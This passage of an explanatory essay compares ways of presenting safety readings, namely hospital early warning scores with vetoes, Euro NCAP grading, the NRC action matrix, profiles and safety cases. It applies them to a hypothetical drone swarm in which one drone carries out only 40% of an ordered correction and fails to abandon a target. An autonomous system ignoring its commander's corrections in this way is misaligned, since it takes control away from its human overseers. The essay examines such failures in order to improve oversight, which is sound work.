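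A total can also detect trouble that no single reading reveals. Acute illness usually disturbs several vital signs at once, so a patient with four slightly abnormal readings may be in more danger than one with a single bad reading. In *Predicting serious adverse events or a safety net*, Haegdorens (2023) defends the combined score as a valuable guide for staff who apply it thoughtfully, and argues that critics sometimes expect too much of it.

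### A total with a veto

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) combines a total with a veto, a rule that lets one extreme reading trigger action whatever the total is. Nurses give each of six signs 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. Here are two invented patients, with points from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017):

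| Sign | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 16 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 0 | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 88 | 3 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 84 | 0 | 96 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 36.8 °C | 0 | 37.4 °C | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** | | **5** |

Patient B needs an urgent assessment because the total is 5, although no single sign is alarming. Patient A's total is 3, but all 3 points are for one sign, a score marked in red on the chart. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), staff must then repeat the measurements at least hourly, and the medical team must review the patient. Without a red score, a total of 3 normally requires an assessment by a nurse and measurements every four to six hours.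 A total of 7 or more requires an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

Normal signs score 0, so they can't dilute an abnormal one as they would in an average. If the hospital added ten more normal measurements to patient A's chart, the total would still be 3.

The veto was stronger in the 2012 version, where a single red reading counted as much as a total of 5. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues tested this in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values*, using 942,887 sets of observations from one English hospital. For patients with a total of 3 that came from one red reading, the odds of death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours were about a quarter of those for patients with a total of 5.

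The veto was also expensive:

| Rule for calling a doctor | Calls per day | Adverse outcomes detected per day |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 (93.6%) |
| Total of 5 or more, or any red reading | 307 | 3.08 (96.3%) |

With the total alone, doctors answered about 74 calls for each outcome detected. The veto added 87 calls and 0.09 detected outcomes a day, or nearly 1,000 extra calls for each extra outcome. The College cited this analysis when it downgraded the red reading in 2017.

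The result may understate the value of a veto. Staff at the hospital could call for help whenever they were worried, and a single very low blood pressure reading is likely to worry them. If they acted on it and prevented a cardiac arrest, the data would make the reading look less dangerous than it was. The number of false alarms a veto adds also varies between wards. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* found that adding a veto to a score for frail older patients produced about 14 alarms for each extra event detected, 13 of them false. That study counted different events, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but staff might well accept 14 alarms per extra event even if they would reject 1,000.

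Jarvis and colleagues suggest keeping a veto but setting its limits at more extreme values, perhaps where a single vital sign carries the same risk as a total score of 5. The designer of a control score could do the same with trial data. If commanders fail to recover control in 10% of missions at the limit for the total score, the designer would set the veto on corrections at the reading where commanders also fail in 10% of missions.

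The evidence for NEWS is mixed. The Royal College of Physicians reports that NEWS predicted the same three outcomes better than 33 other early warning scores in almost 200,000 sets of observations. Results elsewhere were weaker. On the measure proposed above for the drone trial, where guessing gives 0.5, *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* reported 0.69 for deaths among 1,586 emergency patients, and found that a system that looked only for single extreme readings also predicted poorly. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* found 0.65 in California and 0.62 in Illinois for death or intensive care among patients without suspected infection. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee better treatment, and *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* notes little evidence that such scores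 reduce deaths.

For some people with chronic lung disease, the right oxygen saturation is 88 to 92%, but the original scale gave that range 2 or 3 points. Doctors warned that staff might give these patients more oxygen to lower the score, which can be dangerous. The 2017 version has a second scale on which 88 to 92% scores 0. Similarly, drones that deliberately keep radio silence would need their own limit on how old a briefing can be.

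The College also gives staff a veto. If they are worried about a patient, they should call for help whatever the score. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, combines the two approaches for suspected sepsis by having an extreme reading prompt a clinician's judgement. In the flowchart in NICE's *Evaluating risk of severe illness or death in acute healthcare settings*, a clinician reviews any single reading that scores 3 and, if the infection is the likely cause, raises the patient's risk by at least one level.

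### A veto at minute 28

At minute 28 of the river scenario, the six indicators average 0.78, which means elevated monitoring on Sahoo's scale. Suppose the designer adds a veto that, whenever an indicator is below its alert limit, restricts the drones involved to reversible actions until the commander has reviewed it. Epistemic alignment is 0.58, below its limit of 0.6, so the veto applies. The commander learns that the dispute over the target caused the restriction, which he or she could not tell from 0.58 alone.

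The veto does not catch the drone that mostly ignored its order, because normalisation has raised its correction indicator to 0.67, above the alert limit of 0.6. A caption in Sahoo's paper wrongly describes both indicators as below their limits at this moment. A veto should therefore use the measured ratio of 0.4, which fails the certification standard. It would then report two problems, and a belief reset would clear only one of them, so the drone would stay restricted until it obeyed.

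### A balance requirement

A veto treats each reading separately, but sometimes the danger lies in a combination. A car that steers very well on the motorway gives its driver a reason to stop watching. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, built this into the grading of assisted driving systems that it introduced in 2020. Testers give up to 100 points each for driver engagement (including how the car monitors the driver and whether the marketing exaggerates what it can do), for vehicle assistance (how well it controls speed and steering), and for safety backup (what it does in an emergency or if the driver stops responding). The total is

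lower of driver engagement and vehicle assistance + safety backup.

In the first round of tests, Tesla's Model 3 got 36 for engagement, 87 for assistance and 95 for backup. Its total of 36 + 95 = 131 earned the grade "Moderate", the second lowest of four. Adding backup to the average of engagement and assistance would have given 156.5, enough for "Good". Under the actual rule, Tesla could gain nothing by improving the steering further and had to keep drivers more involved instead.

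The rule still lets one half of the total offset the other, so a high score for backup can make up for low engagement. It also gives a car with 36 points for both engagement and assistance the same result as a car with 36 for engagement and 87 for assistance. The second car may be more dangerous because its driver has more reason to trust it. Euro NCAP revises its protocols every few years, so buyers should compare grades only within the same version.

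A designer could grade drones on both how long they operate without needing help and how well their commander answers factual questions about them. Needing less help would then earn a higher grade only if the commander still knew what the drones were doing.

### A decision table without a sum

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives each safety indicator a colour, from green through white and yellow to red, instead of adding the indicators up. For example, the indicator for unplanned shutdowns, or scrams, is green up to three per 7,000 hours of operation. Problems that inspectors find are coloured in the same way. A table called the action matrix then assigns the plant to one of five columns according to the number, colour and area of its problems. The column determines the response, which ranges from routine inspection, through larger special inspections and meetings with more senior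 officials, to a ban on operating in the last column.

One yellow result is enough to put a plant in the third column, and one red result puts it in the fourth, however many others are green. This works like a veto, but the table can also rank several mild problems in the same area as more serious than the same number scattered across the plant, which an average cannot do. The matrix loses detail within each colour. A plant with no scrams and a plant just below the scram limit are both green, and since most American reactors are in the first column, the matrix gives little information about which of them is best run.

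A table for the drone swarm might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| All readings meet their standards | No restriction |
| One reading slightly below its standard | The commander reviews it within five minutes |
| One drone fails an order | That drone takes only reversible actions until it obeys |
| One drone fails an order and disputes the facts behind it | The same limit for every drone that relied on the same evidence |

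The last row applies at minute 28. Three drones had accepted the false sensor data, so the software would restrict those three and let the other five continue. Under Sahoo's score, all eight are restricted. A cautious commander might prefer that, because the other five could still receive the false data. But the table shows the choice, and a reviewer can dispute that row without reopening the others.

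### A profile with separate minimum standards

A profile lists each reading beside its required minimum, with no total. Nayak and colleagues require such a check alongside their weighted score for cyber weapons. Against a mostly civilian target, a weapon needs at least 0.93 on Override and 0.85 on each of the other four dimensions. Volt Typhoon, the best-scoring real operation, has a total of 0.66. Its profile shows that Override falls short by 0.32 and no other dimension by more than 0.20. Nayak and colleagues trace the Override shortfall to an abort command that needed a classified channel, so an engineer would know where to start.

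Here is a profile for minute 28, with Sahoo's alert limits as the minimum standards, except for corrections, where the standard is the certification ratio:

| Reading | At minute 28 | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders understood as intended | 0.91 | At least 0.70 | Met |
| Response to the latest order, worst drone | 40% of the ordered change | At least 60% | Missed by 20 points |
| Largest gap in confidence between commander and drones | 42 points | At most 40 points | Missed by 2 points |
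| Irreversibility budget left | 71% | At least 30% | Met |
| Freshness of the last briefing | 0.80 | At least 0.50 | Met |
| Responsive drones | 8 of 8 | At least 6 of 8 | Met |

The score of 0.58 comes from the gap in confidence, which misses its standard by two percentage points. The drone's failure to follow the order is a much larger failure. A commander who saw only 0.58 might spend the next few minutes on the dispute about the target, while one who saw the profile would deal with the drone first. The profile also shows the doubtful count of eight responsive drones next to the failed order, so the commander can see that the two conflict.

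A score of 0.58 can also have a much less serious cause. If the only problem were a late briefing, the commander could fix it in about a minute. The score and the restriction would be the same in both cases.

### A safety case

All these formats rest on the assumption that the readings matter for the mission. A safety case makes that assumption explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. Its main claim might be that the commander needs at most 30 seconds to stop any drone from attacking, in daylight and with a working radio link. That claim depends on others: the commander notices the problem in time, the link delivers the order, the drone obeys, and a drone that loses its link breaks off the attack.

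Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a control score is one piece of evidence among several. For instance, a drone's obedience to probes doesn't show that it will abandon a target. The case should also include the conditions that would defeat it. At minute 28, a drone has failed to abandon a target when told to. The claim that the drones obey no longer holds, so the argument for the mission fails regardless of the score.

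A safety case can be as uninformative as a bad score. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Paying a reviewer to look for gaps in a safety case helps more than making the document longer.

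### What the alternatives cost

Profiles take longer to read than a single number. Software can shorten them by showing only the standards that a swarm misses, which would leave two lines at minute 28. But the commander would then see only what the software selects, and would not have noticed the doubtful count of responsive drones.

Comparison also becomes harder, because one swarm is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every reading. If six readings varied independently, one of two randomly chosen swarms would be better on all six in only 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, of cases. The share would be higher in practice because readings tend to rise and fall together, but a regulator would often have no ranking to publish. Publishing none can be correct. If one force has obedient drones and tired commanders, and another has less obedient drones and rested commanders, which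 one a single score ranks higher depends on the score's weights.

More minimum standards also mean more false failures. If each of six readings has an independent 5% chance of falling below its standard through measurement error, at least one will fail 26% of the time. A total is less sensitive to error in a single reading. The hypothetical defensive system that Nayak and colleagues describe scores 0.85 on Predict, exactly the minimum, so any lower rating would fail the separate check, but its total would still pass if Predict fell by almost 0.14.

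Separate standards still require value judgements, which are easier to see than in a single score but just as hard to make. Somebody chose 60% for corrections and 40 points for the gap in confidence, just as somebody chooses the weights in an average. Nayak and colleagues point out that automated cyber defences often have no real-time abort command, because their value lies in reacting faster than people can. A strict minimum for Override would rule out these systems. A lower minimum, with stricter standards for Predict and Audit, would permit them even though nobody could stop them in the middle of a mistake.

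### Who needs which format

The best format depends on the decision:

| User | Decision | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction software | What each drone may do now | Decision table with vetoes |
| Commander of one swarm | What to repair first | Profile in ordinary units, with missed standards at the top |
| Commander of several swarms | Which swarm to look at first | Single score, with the profile one step away |
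| Procurement agency | Whether to buy the drones | Separate minimum standards |
| Regulator | Where to send inspectors | Colours and an action matrix |
| Authority that approves a type of mission | Whether the drones are acceptable for this use | Safety case |

These users can share the same measurements. The software would store the correction ratio of 0.4 once, with the drone, the order and the time. The commander would see it as a missed standard, the regulator as a colour, and the authority as evidence against a claim in the safety case. If the software kept only the composite score of 0.58, none of them could recover the 0.4.
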